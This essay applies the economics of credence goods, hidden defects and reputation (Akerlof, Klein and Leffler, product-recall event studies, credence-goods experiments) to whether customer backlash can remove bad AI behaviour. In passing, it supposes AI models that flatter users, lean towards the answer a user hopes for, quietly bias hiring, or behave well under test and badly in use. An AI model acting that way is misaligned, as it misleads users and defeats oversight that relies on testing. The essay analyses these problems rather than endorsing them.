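# Hidden product harms and AI behaviour: what credence goods, asbestos, cigarettes and Vioxx show about the limits of reputation

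## What buyers can and cannot observe

Reputation disciplines a seller when customers can tell that a product was bad, trace the fault to its maker and take their money elsewhere. For many products, at least one of these conditions does not hold. Economists have studied such products since the early 1970s, mostly as credence goods. These are products and services, such as car repairs and medical treatment, that buyers have to take partly on trust. AI models present the same problem, because they give advice and write software for people who often cannot check the work. Whether public anger and customer choice will eliminate bad behaviour in these models depends a good deal on what their users can observe.

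Suppose a tenant's boiler fails, and she asks an AI model whether she may withhold rent until the landlord repairs it. The model answers that she may if she gives written notice, and drafts the notice. She sends it, and a week later the boiler is working again.

- Before she asks, she can compare the price of the service with others, and find out whether it accepts a photograph of her lease.
- Afterwards she can judge whether the answer was clear, whether the letter read well and whether she has hot water.
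- She will probably never learn whether a phone call would have got the same repair, whether the letter put her at a risk of eviction that happened not to come true, or whether the model leaned towards "yes" because her question showed that she hoped for it.

In 1970, the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, whose quality buyers can judge before buying, from experience goods, whose quality they learn through use. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, for which buyers cannot judge the quality, or the fit to their needs, even after use. *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation* (Bester and Dahm) lists legal advice as an example, along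 with medical advice and repairs.

Most products, including the tenant's answer, have qualities of all three kinds. A diner can read the price of a restaurant meal on the menu and judge its taste by eating it, but never inspects the kitchen's hygiene. Calling a whole product a credence good is shorthand for saying that the buyer cannot check the qualities that matter most.

### Two meanings of "credence good"

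Economists use the term "credence good" in two ways, and *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2017) describes the two literatures as more or less separate. The difference matters for reputation because the customer ends up with evidence in only one of the two cases.

In one usage of the term "credence good", the buyer sees the result but does not know what was needed. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) gives the example of a car that will not start. It needs either oil or a new engine, and the driver cannot tell which.

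| | Car needs oil | Car needs a new engine |
|---|---|---|
| Garage adds oil | Car runs | Car does not run |
| Garage replaces the engine | Car runs | Car runs |

A driver goes home satisfied after honest service, but also after two of the three kinds of cheating. Only undertreatment, too little service for the problem, leaves a car that does not run. Overtreatment, such as a new engine when the car only needed oil, feels the same as good service. So does overcharging, where the garage adds oil but bills for an engine, unless the driver can check what the mechanic did. A customer who punishes bad results will therefore punish undertreatment but reward overtreatment and overcharging with repeat business.

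Even a visible failure is weak evidence of bad service. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, an article by the economist Winand Emons, points out that a wisdom tooth may start to hurt although it was in perfect condition at the last check-up, so a toothache does not prove neglect. A patient who loses a healthy appendix, meanwhile, has no symptom to complain of. Some evidence suggests that experts treat people differently according to how much those people can observe. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a physician or a physician's relative to undergo one of seven major operations. Physicians may be healthier or warier of surgery, so the figure is only suggestive.

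In the other usage, the buyer knows what she wants but can observe neither the quality she got nor any effect of it. Dulleck and colleagues mention organic food, tuna from boats that spare dolphins, and electricity from low-emission plants. The tuna tastes the same either way, so the customer can't tell from eating it how it was caught. Any harm falls on someone or something other than the buyer and seller, which economists call third-party harm.

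AI models can be credence goods in both senses. The tenant can see that her boiler works, and the only thing she doesn't know is what repair it needed. But suppose an employer sorts job applications with a model that marks down applicants from certain districts. The employer receives a plausible shortlist, and the rejected applicants receive the kind of polite refusal they would have had anyway. Neither has evidence of the bias, and to produce it someone would have to deliberately submit matched applications.

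### Faults that show themselves late

A latent defect is a fault that is present at sale but can be detected only later or with special tests. Buyers may eventually discover a latent defect, perhaps by being harmed, whereas they may never learn the quality of a credence good. The key variable is the delay to exposure, which is the time between the sale and the moment someone traces the harm to the product.

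The longer a harm takes to appear, the harder it is to attribute (to trace to a product, and then to the firm that made it), because the evidence ages and other possible causes accumulate. Kerschbamer and Sutter describe a car that leaves the garage running and breaks down a few weeks later. The mechanic may have botched the repair, but an unrelated part may have failed since then, or the driver may have neglected the maintenance. If the harm is also a common one with many causes, a latent defect can be nearly impossible for the person it harms to detect, and only somebody who compares large groups of users with non-users will find it.

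Software has latent defects too. The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow describes one in *Code is a liability (not an asset)* (2026), a post on his blog Pluralistic. Programs that could not determine a device's location often reported the middle of the area where it might be. That was harmless while companies used the code for purposes such as billing. Other programmers then used it to build services for finding lost and stolen phones, which showed devices with no known location at the centre of the continental United States, in a house in Kansas. Dozens of angry strangers, some armed, went there to demand their phones. The residents had neither bought nor used the software, so they could not respond by taking their business elsewhere.

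### The market for lemons

Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) gives the classic account of what happens to a market when sellers can see quality but buyers cannot. In his example, put into dollars, used cars are spread evenly in quality, from those worth nothing to their owners to those worth $2,000. Buyers value any given car at 50% more than its owner does, so every car ought to change hands.

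At a price of $1,000, owners whose cars are worth more than that to them keep them. The cars on offer are then worth between $0 and $1,000 to their owners, with an average of $500. Buyers value each car at 1.5 times what its owner does, so the average car is worth $750 to them and they will not pay $1,000. If the price falls to $750, owners of cars worth more than $750 also keep them, and the average falls to $375, which is worth about $560 to a buyer. At any price *p* up to $2,000, the average car on offer is worth *p*/2 to its owner and 3*p*/4 to a buyer, which is always less than *p*. Above $2,000 every car is for sale, but the average is worth only $1,500 to buyers, so no car sells at any price.

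Akerlof concluded from this that dishonest sellers drive out honest trade as well as harming the buyers they cheat. He also identified an incentive that applies outside his simplified example. When buyers judge by average quality, most of the reward for good quality goes to sellers as a group, and the seller who provided it gets little.

Used-car markets do exist. Akerlof said he chose cars because they are easy to understand, and he did not claim his example was realistic. In his model, buyers never return and never talk to each other. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that where the law does not protect customers, experts may still serve them honestly to keep their business or to protect a good reputation. The next section gives the condition under which this works.

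A less familiar part of Akerlof's paper may fit AI better. If owners know as little about their cars as buyers do, the market does not collapse. Every owner values a car at the average of $1,000, every buyer values it at $1,500, and they trade at a price in between. Developers of AI models are often in a similar position. In *Intellectual Debt*, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain observes that the engineers behind Inception, a Google system for recognising images, knew how they had built it but not how it got any particular image right. Students at MIT changed the pixels of a cat photograph in ways a person could not see, and the software classified it as guacamole with complete confidence. A developer who does not know about a fault cannot exploit it, but also has no reason to hold the model back from sale. Trade therefore continues with the fault inside the product, without the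 warning that a collapsing market would have given.

### How lost custom could change AI models

A disposition is a model's stable tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances, whether or not users have seen it. A glass on a shelf is fragile even if nobody has dropped it. Similarly, a model may be disposed to agree with a false claim when a user insists on it, even if no user has done so yet.

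Reputational selection is the process by which lost customers and public criticism make some AI behaviours rarer but not others. It removes a bad disposition only if six things happen in order, and each of them can fail.

1. The model behaves badly where someone could see it. If the circumstances that bring out the disposition have not arisen, there is nothing to complain about. A product may also behave well under test and badly on the road, as Volkswagen's diesels did.
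2. Somebody notices and minds. The tenant with hot water does not notice. Other users notice and are pleased, which is the trouble with flattery.
3. That person attributes the behaviour to a particular model. A long delay can prevent this, and so can a harm with many ordinary causes. So can a model that sits unnamed inside another firm's product.
4. Customers leave, or critics make enough noise to cost the developer something. Neither need follow if the harm falls on third parties, if users find it hard to give the product up, or if every rival model has the same fault.
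5. The developer retrains the model or withdraws it. Retraining aims at the behaviour people complained about, and may suppress those instances while the tendency behind them survives in cases nobody reported.
6. The stock of models in use changes. Copies that customers run on their own machines stay as they were, and the software an old model wrote goes on running after the model has gone.

Bad behaviour is in some ways easier to detect in AI than in car repair. All copies of a model share its dispositions, so one well-recorded incident is evidence against every copy, whereas one mechanic's dishonesty is little evidence against the garage across the street. Users often keep a transcript, and others can put the same question to the same model to see whether the behaviour recurs. In a service with a hundred million conversations a day, a behaviour that occurs once in a million conversations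 will occur about a hundred times a day, and one screenshot may be enough to expose it.

But all of this speeds up the process only for behaviour that users would recognise as bad when they see it. A hundred tenants a day may get the same poor advice about rent, but if their boilers come back on, they won't realise the advice was poor and won't post screenshots of it.

### Where the asbestos comparison comes from

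Several writers have compared the risk of AI to asbestos, but they have not all meant the same thing. The comparison goes back at least to 18 June 2019, when Zittrain spoke at a conference on precision medicine in Boston. He said that AI is everywhere although nobody explicitly installed it, with "possibly some latent bad effects" that people might regret once it was too hard to remove. *What if healthcare AI is the next asbestos?* (Mathias, 2019) reports the date and the remark, which also appears in *Will artificial intelligence replace doctors?* (Berkman Klein Center, 2019). Mathias adds that Zittrain thought AI especially troublesome because people can so easily trick it into false conclusions.

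*Intellectual Debt*, a version of which The New Yorker published that July, gives the reasoning. People run up intellectual debt when they use answers that work without knowing why. They used aspirin this way for almost a century, from its discovery in 1897 to an explanation in 1995. Zittrain expects that people will be so charmed by machine learning's accurate predictions that they will embed it in larger systems, "like the asbestos of yesteryear", and forget about it, while the human judges who might have caught its errors step aside. By August 2020 he had added, in a comment to Gizmodo that appears in Berkman Klein Center's *Are We Already Living in a Tech Dystopia?* (2020), that the technology spreads because it seems to work so well.

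Doctorow uses the asbestos comparison differently from Zittrain. In Pluralistic's *The real (economic) AI apocalypse is nigh* (2025), he argues that salesmen will persuade employers to replace workers with AI that cannot do the job, and that the AI companies will then run out of money and switch it off, by which time the workers will have scattered. The asbestos is the long clean-up that follows. Customers would see much of that harm at once, as bad service. In his January 2026 post, which is closer to Zittrain, the asbestos is the enormous quantity of AI-written software that works today but that nobody designed to fail safely when conditions change. Doctorow ties this to a claim that AI cannot do software engineering at all, but the worry does not depend on that claim, because a very capable model could also produce code that passes every check on the day of delivery and later breaks in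 circumstances no one thought to test.

Zittrain's asbestos comparison is more useful for understanding reputational selection because it concerns harm that people fail to notice and then fail to trace. Doctorow's is mainly about the last step, the cost of removing a bad product after it has been installed. Neither comparison covers whether the firms that sold asbestos lost customers over it, or how long that took.

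## When the threat of lost custom keeps sellers honest

In Akerlof's used-car market, buyers never return and never tell each other about sellers. But most firms need their customers to come back, which gives even a dishonest owner a reason to serve them well. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) worked out when this reason is strong enough to keep a seller honest without help from courts or regulators.

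Their assumptions favour reputation as a check on cheating. Buyers cannot judge quality before they pay, but they know which firm made the product. If a firm cheats one buyer, every buyer hears of it before the next purchase, and nobody forgets. The firm cannot reopen in the same trade under a new name. Its managers want only to make money and do not value honesty for its own sake.

Even under these conditions, firms cheat if competition has driven the price down to cost. Suppose a tin of good paint costs $30 to make, including an ordinary return on the owner's investment, and a tin of poor paint costs $20. Decorators buy once a year and cannot tell the two apart until the paint has been on a wall for some months. If good paint sells at $30, an honest firm makes no extra profit in any year. A firm that fills its tins with poor paint makes an extra $10 on each, and the customers it then loses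 would have brought it no extra profit if it had stayed honest. Decorators can work this out, so they refuse to pay more than $20 for any paint, and nobody makes the good kind.

A higher price solves the problem. At $33, an honest firm makes $3 a tin every year. Cheating would still bring in an extra $10 a tin, but only once, and the firm would lose all its later profits. At an interest rate of 5%, $3 a year for ever is worth $60 today, so the firm stays honest. The lowest price that works is $30.50, because 50 cents a year for ever is worth $10. Klein and Leffler's own version makes honesty harder to sustain, since it lets a cheating firm expand production and sell as much as it can before customers find out. They still conclude that, at 5%, some price will be high enough to keep the firm honest unless cheating would increase its output by more than 20 times its honest level.

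A price above cost normally attracts new firms, which would push the price back down. Klein and Leffler argue that instead of cutting prices, firms compete by spending money on things that would be worthless without their reputation, such as advertising. The spending uses up the extra profit but leaves the firm with something to lose, so buyers can reasonably take heavy advertising as a sign that a firm intends to keep its promises. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, treats the higher price as repayment for the cost of building a reputation. Nobody trusts a new paint firm, so it has to sell good paint for a year at the $20 price of poor paint, losing $10 a tin. The later premium of 50 cents a year exactly repays that loss. An honest firm therefore earns only an ordinary return over its whole life, but it would lose money if it started to cheat.

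### What happens when buyers find out slowly

The price of $30.50 is enough only if decorators discover poor paint within a year. An earlier version of Shapiro's article, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), works out the effect of a longer delay. Each extra year gives a cheating firm another year of savings and postpones the punishment, so an honest firm needs a larger premium. With a delay of *n* years, the price has to be at least $20 + $10 × 1.05ⁿ. If poor paint takes ten years to peel, the minimum price is about $36. If it takes thirty years, the minimum is about $63, more than twice what the good paint costs to make, and many decorators would rather buy the poor paint.

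Qualities that buyers may never notice have a similar effect. Shapiro's example is safety features, which people can own for years without needing. If decorators had only a one-in-ten chance each year of discovering what was in the tin, the premium would have to be $5 instead of 50 cents. A legal minimum standard lowers the premium, because it reduces what a firm can save by cheating. If nobody could sell paint that cost less than $25 to make, the price needed with a thirty-year delay would fall from $63 to about $47. But decorators who were happy with $20 paint would be worse off, and somebody other than the buyer would have to check the tins.

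In *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, Shapiro (1982) concluded that reputation can work only imperfectly, because it rewards good quality late. A firm that chooses its quality once and for all will choose lower quality than it would if buyers were fully informed.

Reputation can have some effect even when buyers are poor judges of quality. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, studied customers who judge quality imperfectly even after use, and found that better firms still end up with more customers, because fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in others. But this depends on a bad product disappointing people at least somewhat more often than a good one, and the poor advice the tenant received may not disappoint people more often than good advice would.

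Klein and Leffler point out two more ways in which reputation can weaken. If buyers cannot tell which firm made a product, the whole industry bears the loss when one firm cheats, as in Akerlof's market. Cheating is also more profitable when new customers who have not heard about it keep arriving, or when old customers forget. Large firms can exploit this less, because a buyer's friends and relatives are more likely to have dealt with the same firm and can warn the buyer.

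### How much cheating reputation can deter

The same reasoning can show how large a saving a seller would give up to protect its reputation. The calculation here uses invented numbers and simplifies both papers.

The firm whose AI model advised the tenant could pay lawyers to check a sample of the model's answers every week. Users would never see these checks. The firm makes a profit of *m* a year if it does the checks, and saves *c* a year if it skips them. A dollar next year is worth *d* dollars today, where *d* is a little less than 1. If the firm skips the checks, someone exposes it after *L* years. It then starts checking, but loses a share *a* of its profit in every later year.

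Over the *L* years before exposure, the savings are worth, in today's money,

*c*(1 + *d* + … + *d*ᴸ⁻¹) = *c*(1 − *d*ᴸ)/(1 − *d*).

The lost profits start in year *L* and never stop, so they are worth

*a* · *m* · *d*ᴸ/(1 − *d*).

Skimping does not pay if the savings are no larger than the lost profits. Cancelling 1 − *d* on both sides and rearranging gives

*c*/*m* ≤ *a* · *d*ᴸ/(1 − *d*ᴸ).

With *d* = 0.95, this ratio can be as high as 19 if exposure takes one year and the firm then loses all its later profit. A firm making $100 a year would therefore turn down a saving of up to $1,900 a year. The table gives the limit for longer delays and for a firm that loses only a tenth of its later profit.

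| Years until exposure | Largest saving deterred if the firm loses all later profit (*a* = 1) | Largest saving deterred if it loses a tenth (*a* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,900 | $190 |
| 5 | $342 | $34 |
| 10 | $149 | $15 |
| 30 | $27 | $2.70 |
| Never | $0 | $0 |

Reputation is powerful when harm is exposed quickly, even if most customers stay. A firm that expects to lose a tenth of its profit after one year will not skip checks that cost less than $190 per $100 of profit, which probably includes most of the checks it could skip. If exposure takes thirty years, even the prospect of losing every customer will not stop the firm from skipping checks that cost $30 per $100 of profit. Asbestos is close to the thirty-year case, because its harm appeared decades after the sale.

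The limit also depends on how much the people in charge care about the future. A manager who expects to move on in a few years may act as if *d* were 0.8. If exposure comes after five years and the firm then loses all later profit, this lowers the largest saving deterred from $342 to $49. But if profits and savings both grow by 4% a year, the thirty-year limit rises from $27 to about $229, because most of the firm's profits are still to come when the exposure arrives. A young firm in a growing market therefore has more reason to worry about distant exposure than the table suggests, provided it expects to survive that long.

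A court can add to the punishment. If the firm also has to pay damages *D* at the time of exposure, skimping does not pay as long as

*c*(1 − *d*ᴸ)/(1 − *d*) ≤ *d*ᴸ · [*a* · *m*/(1 − *d*) + *D*].

Suppose the checks cost $20 a year, the firm makes $100 a year, and exposure would cost it a tenth of its later profit. If exposure takes one year, the lost custom is worth $190 today, far more than the $20 saved, and no damages are needed. If exposure takes thirty years, the savings are worth $314 today and the lost custom only $43. Damages in year thirty would have to be about $1,260 to make up the difference, roughly twice the $600 the firm saved over the period. If all the harm fell on people who were not customers, and no customer left, damages would have to be about $1,460. The firm would also have to still exist and be able to pay. Whether courts can deliver damages on that scale is legally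 disputed.

### What share prices show

Economists cannot observe *a* directly, but they can see how a firm's share price changes when its misconduct becomes public. If investors expect customers to leave, they will pay less for the shares at once, long before the lost sales appear in the accounts.

An event study separates this fall from ordinary market movements. Researchers estimate how a share usually moves with the market, using perhaps a year of prices from before the announcement. The abnormal return is the actual return on the day minus the return that this pattern predicts. If a share usually rises by 1% when the market rises by 1%, but falls by 2% on such a day, its abnormal return is −3%. Researchers add up the abnormal returns over a few days around the announcement, average them over many firms, and subtract fines, compensation and other costs they can measure. They call what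 remains the reputational loss.

In the United States, news of misconduct often comes out over several years, as an investigation opens, a regulator reaches a decision and investors sue. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, avoided much of this problem by studying British cases from 2001 to 2011. At that time, British regulators normally kept an investigation secret until they had established misconduct and fixed the penalty, and investors there hardly ever sued, so one announcement contained nearly all the news. Armour and colleagues excluded cases in which information had leaked or other news could have moved the share price, which left 40 announcements, mostly about financial companies.

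| Average, as a share of the firm's market value | All 40 cases | Customers or investors harmed (26) | Third parties harmed (14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in value over three days | −1.68% | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fines and compensation | 0.27% | 0.31% | 0.19% |
| Change not explained by those payments | −1.41% | −2.31% | +0.43% |

For a firm worth £1 billion, the average fall would be £16.8 million. Fines and compensation account for £2.7 million of this, and the remaining £14.1 million is the reputational loss. That loss is about five times fines and compensation together and about nine times the average fine, the comparison Armour and colleagues emphasise.

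The average covers two kinds of misconduct, and share prices reacted very differently to them. When a firm had harmed its own customers or investors, for instance by selling them unsuitable mortgage policies, its shares fell and did not recover over the next ten days. Shares in firms that had harmed only third parties, for instance by failing to guard against money laundering, rose slightly on average, though the rise was not statistically significant. Regulators had fined these firms slightly more heavily, so lenient fines cannot explain the difference.

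Armour and colleagues also checked whether share prices fell only because investors expected the firm to lose the profits from a practice it would now have to stop. The share-price losses were no larger for practices that had clearly raised profits, such as mis-selling, than for failings that had not, such as poor protection of customers' confidential information. That makes reputation the more likely explanation, though a share price reflects only investors' forecast of what customers, lenders and others will do, not how many customers left.

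Fourteen cases is a small sample, and the third-party estimate is so imprecise that an average fall of 1% would be within the margin of error. Half of the cases were also failures to report transactions properly, which are unlikely to provoke public anger. But the pattern held when Armour and colleagues added back the cases they had excluded, and American research has found a similar one. *Does Reputation Work to Discipline Corporate Misconduct?* (2012), a survey of that research by the finance professor Jonathan Karpoff, reports large reputational losses for firms that cheated their customers and for firms that committed accounting fraud, where reputation accounted for about two thirds of the fall in value. Reputational losses for environmental violations were negligible. Armour and colleagues also cite a study by Haslem, Hutton and Smith that found smaller losses in a broad sample of corporate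 lawsuits, perhaps because it included less serious cases.

The difference makes sense if customers mostly protect themselves. A bank that cheats its customers may cheat the next one too, so the next one has a reason to ask for better terms or go elsewhere. Someone who buys steel from a polluting mill gets the same steel as before. In the illustration, *a* is close to zero for third-party harm, so deterrence has to come from the fine or the damages. Armour and colleagues draw this conclusion in *Regulatory sanctions and reputational damage in financial markets*, a short summary of their research on VoxEU, and argue for much larger penalties when the victims do not trade with the firm. Customers can still care about third parties, as people who pay extra for dolphin-safe tuna do. Volkswagen's diesels are a larger test of how much customers care, because the exhaust harmed people who had never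 bought one.

### The dispute over product recalls

Product recalls are closer to hidden defects than financial misconduct is, because the firm has sold a faulty product and buyers had not noticed the fault. But the evidence on recalls is much less settled.

Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, found that carmakers' shareholders lost far more from recalls than the repairs cost. According to Jovanovic (2020), in *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, they estimated the loss at twelve times the direct cost of the recall. Jarrell and Peltzman concluded that losses of this size were enough to deter carmakers from allowing defects.

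Bromiley and Marcus (1989), in *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior*, challenged that conclusion. They took 147 large recalls by American carmakers, from four two-year periods between 1967 and 1983, and kept the 91 that the Wall Street Journal had not foreshadowed. Share prices fell by an abnormal 0.64% over the day before and the day of the announcement. On the sixth and seventh trading days afterwards, they rose by an abnormal 1.11%, more than cancelling the fall. None of the periods Jarrell and Peltzman measured had included the sixth day.

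It is hard to explain why share prices would rebound after exactly six days, and Bromiley and Marcus allowed that the rebound might be a fluke. Their other results do not depend on it. The only period with a significant average fall was 1977–78, when the regulator was recalling more cars than the industry made. Chrysler, then in danger of bankruptcy, and Ford, in the middle of a scandal over its Pinto, accounted for much of that fall.

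Individual recalls were even less informative. About 5% of the tests were significant at the 5% level, as one would expect if recalls had no effect. Around four in ten recalls coincided with a rise in the share price, and on 64% of recall days the Journal also carried other news about the same company. A manager who followed the share price after a handful of recalls would learn very little, and might even conclude that investors did not mind. An average effect that emerges only across 91 cases may not be visible enough to deter managers.

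Later work has not settled the argument. In a student thesis, *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices*, Stephan examined 201 American car recalls from 1980 to 2016 and found no significant average effect on share prices. But after Bridgestone recalled Firestone tyres that investigators had linked to rollover accidents in Ford Explorers, both Bridgestone and Ford at first lost far more market value than the direct costs could explain, according to *Market Overreaction to Product Recall Revisited* (2004).

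Pozo and Schroeder (2015) found that food companies lost an average of 0.63% of their market value within five days of a recall, and 1.15% when the recalled food was in the class most dangerous to health. For the average firm in their sample, worth about $9.4 billion, the larger loss comes to roughly $109 million. Investors seem to react most when the danger is serious and easy to understand, which is some evidence that reputation works for harms people can see.

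Even large losses after a recall may give firms too little reason to put effort into quality. Jovanovic built a model in which buyers cannot observe that effort and treat each recall as a sign that the firm made too little. Fitted to data on makers of transport equipment from 1978 to 2007, the model implies that reputation accounted for about 8.3% of a firm's value, and that buyers and sellers together got only 26% of the benefit they would have had if buyers could have paid directly for effort. The calculation uses Jarrell and Peltzman's ratio of twelve to one, so the doubts about their estimate apply here too. If the true losses were smaller, reputation would presumably have done even less to encourage effort.

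### The chance of being caught

Bromiley and Marcus also objected that a firm deciding whether to sell a defective product has to multiply the cost of exposure by its probability, however that cost is estimated. If *I* is what the firm gains from the defect, *P* the probability of a recall and *C* the cost of the recall, the expected gain is *I* − *P* × *C*. A recall that costs ten times what the firm gained is no deterrent if the firm thinks the chance of a recall is one in twenty.

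Bromiley and Marcus tested this on figures from the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could have been made safer for $11 to $23 per car. By 1978, the American road safety regulator had linked the problem to 27 deaths and 24 serious injuries. For 1.5 million cars, Bromiley and Marcus estimated that leaving the tank unchanged saved Ford $16.5–34.5 million in 1981 dollars, and that getting the car to market sooner earned it another $12.4–20.1 million. Lawsuits cost it $23.6–33.6 million. Without a recall, Ford would have come out $5.3–21 million ahead, so the courts alone would not have deterred it.

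They put the cost of a recall at between $33.8 million and $150.8 million. The defect stops being profitable when the probability of a recall exceeds the gain divided by this cost. This threshold is about 4% with the smallest gain and the most expensive recall, and about 62% with the largest gain and the cheapest recall. Someone who thought a recall unlikely could therefore have concluded either that the defect was profitable or that it wasn't.

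Most of the range in the estimated cost of a recall comes from lost custom. The low estimate assumes that sales fell by 5% for one month, which would have cost about $1 million in profit. The high estimate, $98 million, includes the drop of 33,000 in Ford's Pinto sales the following year and the roughly $65 million it paid dealers in bonuses to keep the cars selling. So even for one of the car industry's most notorious defects, with the sales figures available, estimates of the cost of lost custom differed by more than a factor of fifty.

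### Misconduct that nobody exposes

Event studies can include only misconduct that somebody exposed. Armour and colleagues cite a 2014 working paper by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, which estimates that a company has about a 15% chance of engaging in fraud, exposed or not, in any given year. At that rate, about 150 companies in a stock market of 1,000 would commit fraud each year. Armour and colleagues found 83 announcements of penalties against listed companies or their subsidiaries in ten years of British enforcement. The two figures cover different kinds of wrongdoing, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that regulators publicly punish only a small part of all misconduct.

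That estimate covers fraud by companies, and hidden faults in products are harder to count. Somebody at a fraudulent company usually knows about the fraud, and an investigator can find them or their records. When a product slightly raises the rate of a common illness, perhaps nobody knows that it does.

Exposed cases are probably not typical. Somebody noticed the harm, traced it to a firm and thought it worth pursuing, and customers are more likely to react to harm of that kind. Event studies may therefore exaggerate how much a firm would lose if a typical hidden harm came out. They may also understate what reputation achieves, because firms avoid the kinds of cheating that would ruin them, and these studies only measure how share prices respond to cheating that happened.

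The studies also tend to compare the fall in value with the fine, but a firm deciding whether to cheat would compare it with what it stood to gain before it was caught. Suppose the £1 billion firm in the earlier example had been saving £1 million a year by cheating. If it was caught after one year, a reputational loss of £14 million would be 14 times what it had saved. After thirty years, with 5% interest, the savings would have grown to about £70 million, five times the loss.

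## Experiments on expert services with human and AI sellers

Laboratory experiments can measure the cheating that event studies miss. The experimenter decides what each buyer needs and records what each seller provides, so cheating appears in the data even if no buyer notices it. Dulleck and colleagues ran the standard experiment of this kind with 936 undergraduates. Other economists have since used AI models as the sellers.

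### A market in which only the seller knows the problem

Each market had four buyers and four sellers and lasted 16 rounds. In every round, a buyer had either a small or a big problem, with equal probability, and did not know which. A seller could provide a minor treatment, which cost her 2 points, or a major one, which cost her 6. Both cured a small problem, but only the major treatment cured a big one. The buyer received 10 points if the problem was cured and nothing otherwise.

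The seller first posts a price for each treatment. The buyer sees the prices and either stays out, in which case they each receive 1.6 points, or agrees to accept whatever treatment and bill the seller chooses. The seller learns how big the buyer's problem is only after he agrees. Four points were worth one euro, so honesty cost the students a small amount of real money.

Sellers most often asked 6 points for the minor treatment and 8 for the major one. At those prices, buyers and sellers earn the following.

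| Buyer's problem | What the seller does | Seller earns | Buyer earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Minor treatment, charges 6 (honest) | 4 | 4 |
| Small | Minor treatment, charges 8 (overcharging) | 6 | 2 |
| Big | Major treatment, charges 8 (honest) | 2 | 2 |
| Big | Minor treatment, charges 8 (undertreatment and overcharging) | 6 | −8 |

A seller who cares only about money gives everyone the minor treatment and charges everyone 8. A buyer with a big problem finds out at once, because he loses 8 points. But a buyer with a small problem gains 2 points, the same as he would after honest treatment of a big problem, so he cannot tell that the seller overcharged him.

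If buyers foresee this, they expect a cure only half the time, so treatment is worth 5 points to them on average. Since prices are whole numbers, they will pay at most 3. At that price a cheating seller earns 1 point, less than the 1.6 she gets for staying out, so nobody trades if everyone is selfish and knows that everyone else is.

Dulleck and colleagues tested two rules that might make the market work. Under the liability rule, the seller has to provide a treatment that cures the problem. This stops her from undertreating, but she can still charge the higher price for the minor treatment. Under verifiability, she has to charge for the treatment she actually provided, which prevents overcharging but not undertreatment.

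In theory the two rules work equally well. With liability, a buyer can pay 8 points and be sure of a cure. With verifiability, sellers can post prices that make both treatments equally profitable. If a seller charges 6 and 10 points, she earns 4 from either treatment and gains nothing by providing the wrong one, so a buyer who understands this has no reason to stay away.

### What the students did

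| | No safeguards | Liability | Verifiability | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who traded | 45% | 82% | 50% | 82% |
| Big problems undertreated | 53% | Ruled out | 60% | Ruled out |
| Overcharging when possible | 88% | 75% | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Efficiency | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.81 |

Efficiency here is the share of the possible gains from trade that the players achieved. If everyone traded honestly, players would average 3 points a round, 1.4 more than by staying out of the market. Without safeguards they averaged about 1.85, a gain of about 0.25 points, so efficiency was 0.18. Buyers in that market averaged 1 point, less than they would have earned by staying out.

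Liability worked about as well as the theory predicted, but verifiability had almost no effect. Earning the same from both treatments would have kept sellers honest, but only about 4% of the price pairs they posted under verifiability met this condition. They preferred prices such as 6 and 8, which look fair because they split the gains evenly if the seller is honest. However, these prices earn her 4 points for the minor treatment and 2 for the major one.

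The market without safeguards did better than the theory predicted, since some trade took place and some sellers were honest. About 27% of sellers provided the right treatment in all 16 rounds, while 13 of the 48 always gave the minor treatment and charged the higher price. Buyers who had been cured traded again in the next round 57% of the time, compared with 32% for those who had been undertreated. Because buyers could not tell the honest sellers from the dishonest ones, honest sellers also lost business when cheated buyers stayed away.

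In other markets, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before (reputation), choose among all four sellers (competition), or do both. The table gives the efficiency of all 16 combinations.

| | Neither | Reputation | Competition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Verifiability | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Liability | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
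| Liability and verifiability | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

Without safeguards, reputation raised trade from 45% to 63%, but sellers undertreated just as often, and the rise in efficiency to 0.27 was not statistically significant. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that reputation may even have made buyers too trusting. Competition cut the average bill from about 7.1 points to 5.4 and raised trade to 73%, but efficiency stayed low because sellers undertreated 73% of big problems.

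Reputation did reduce overcharging, from 88% to 62%, even though buyers cannot detect overcharging. Sellers may have charged less because it was the cheapest way to earn goodwill. A buyer can see that his bill is low, whatever treatment he needed, and at the most common prices a low bill cost the seller only 2 points, whereas proper treatment of a big problem cost her 4.

Reputation worked best when buyers could see which treatment they got, remember who had provided it and go to another seller. Sellers then undertreated 36% of big problems instead of 60%, and efficiency reached 0.46. Reputation can therefore help when several conditions hold at once, though liability alone did nearly twice as well. But the liability rule in the game always prevented the harm, at no cost and without a trial, which real courts cannot do.

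The experiment has two limitations as evidence about hidden harm, and they bias its results in opposite directions. Buyers knew only how sellers had treated them personally, so the experiment did not test a public scandal, in which one victim's story drives away everyone else. Undertreated buyers also saw the failure in the same round, while asbestos victims had no such notice. Reputation would presumably be even weaker in a game with a harm like that.

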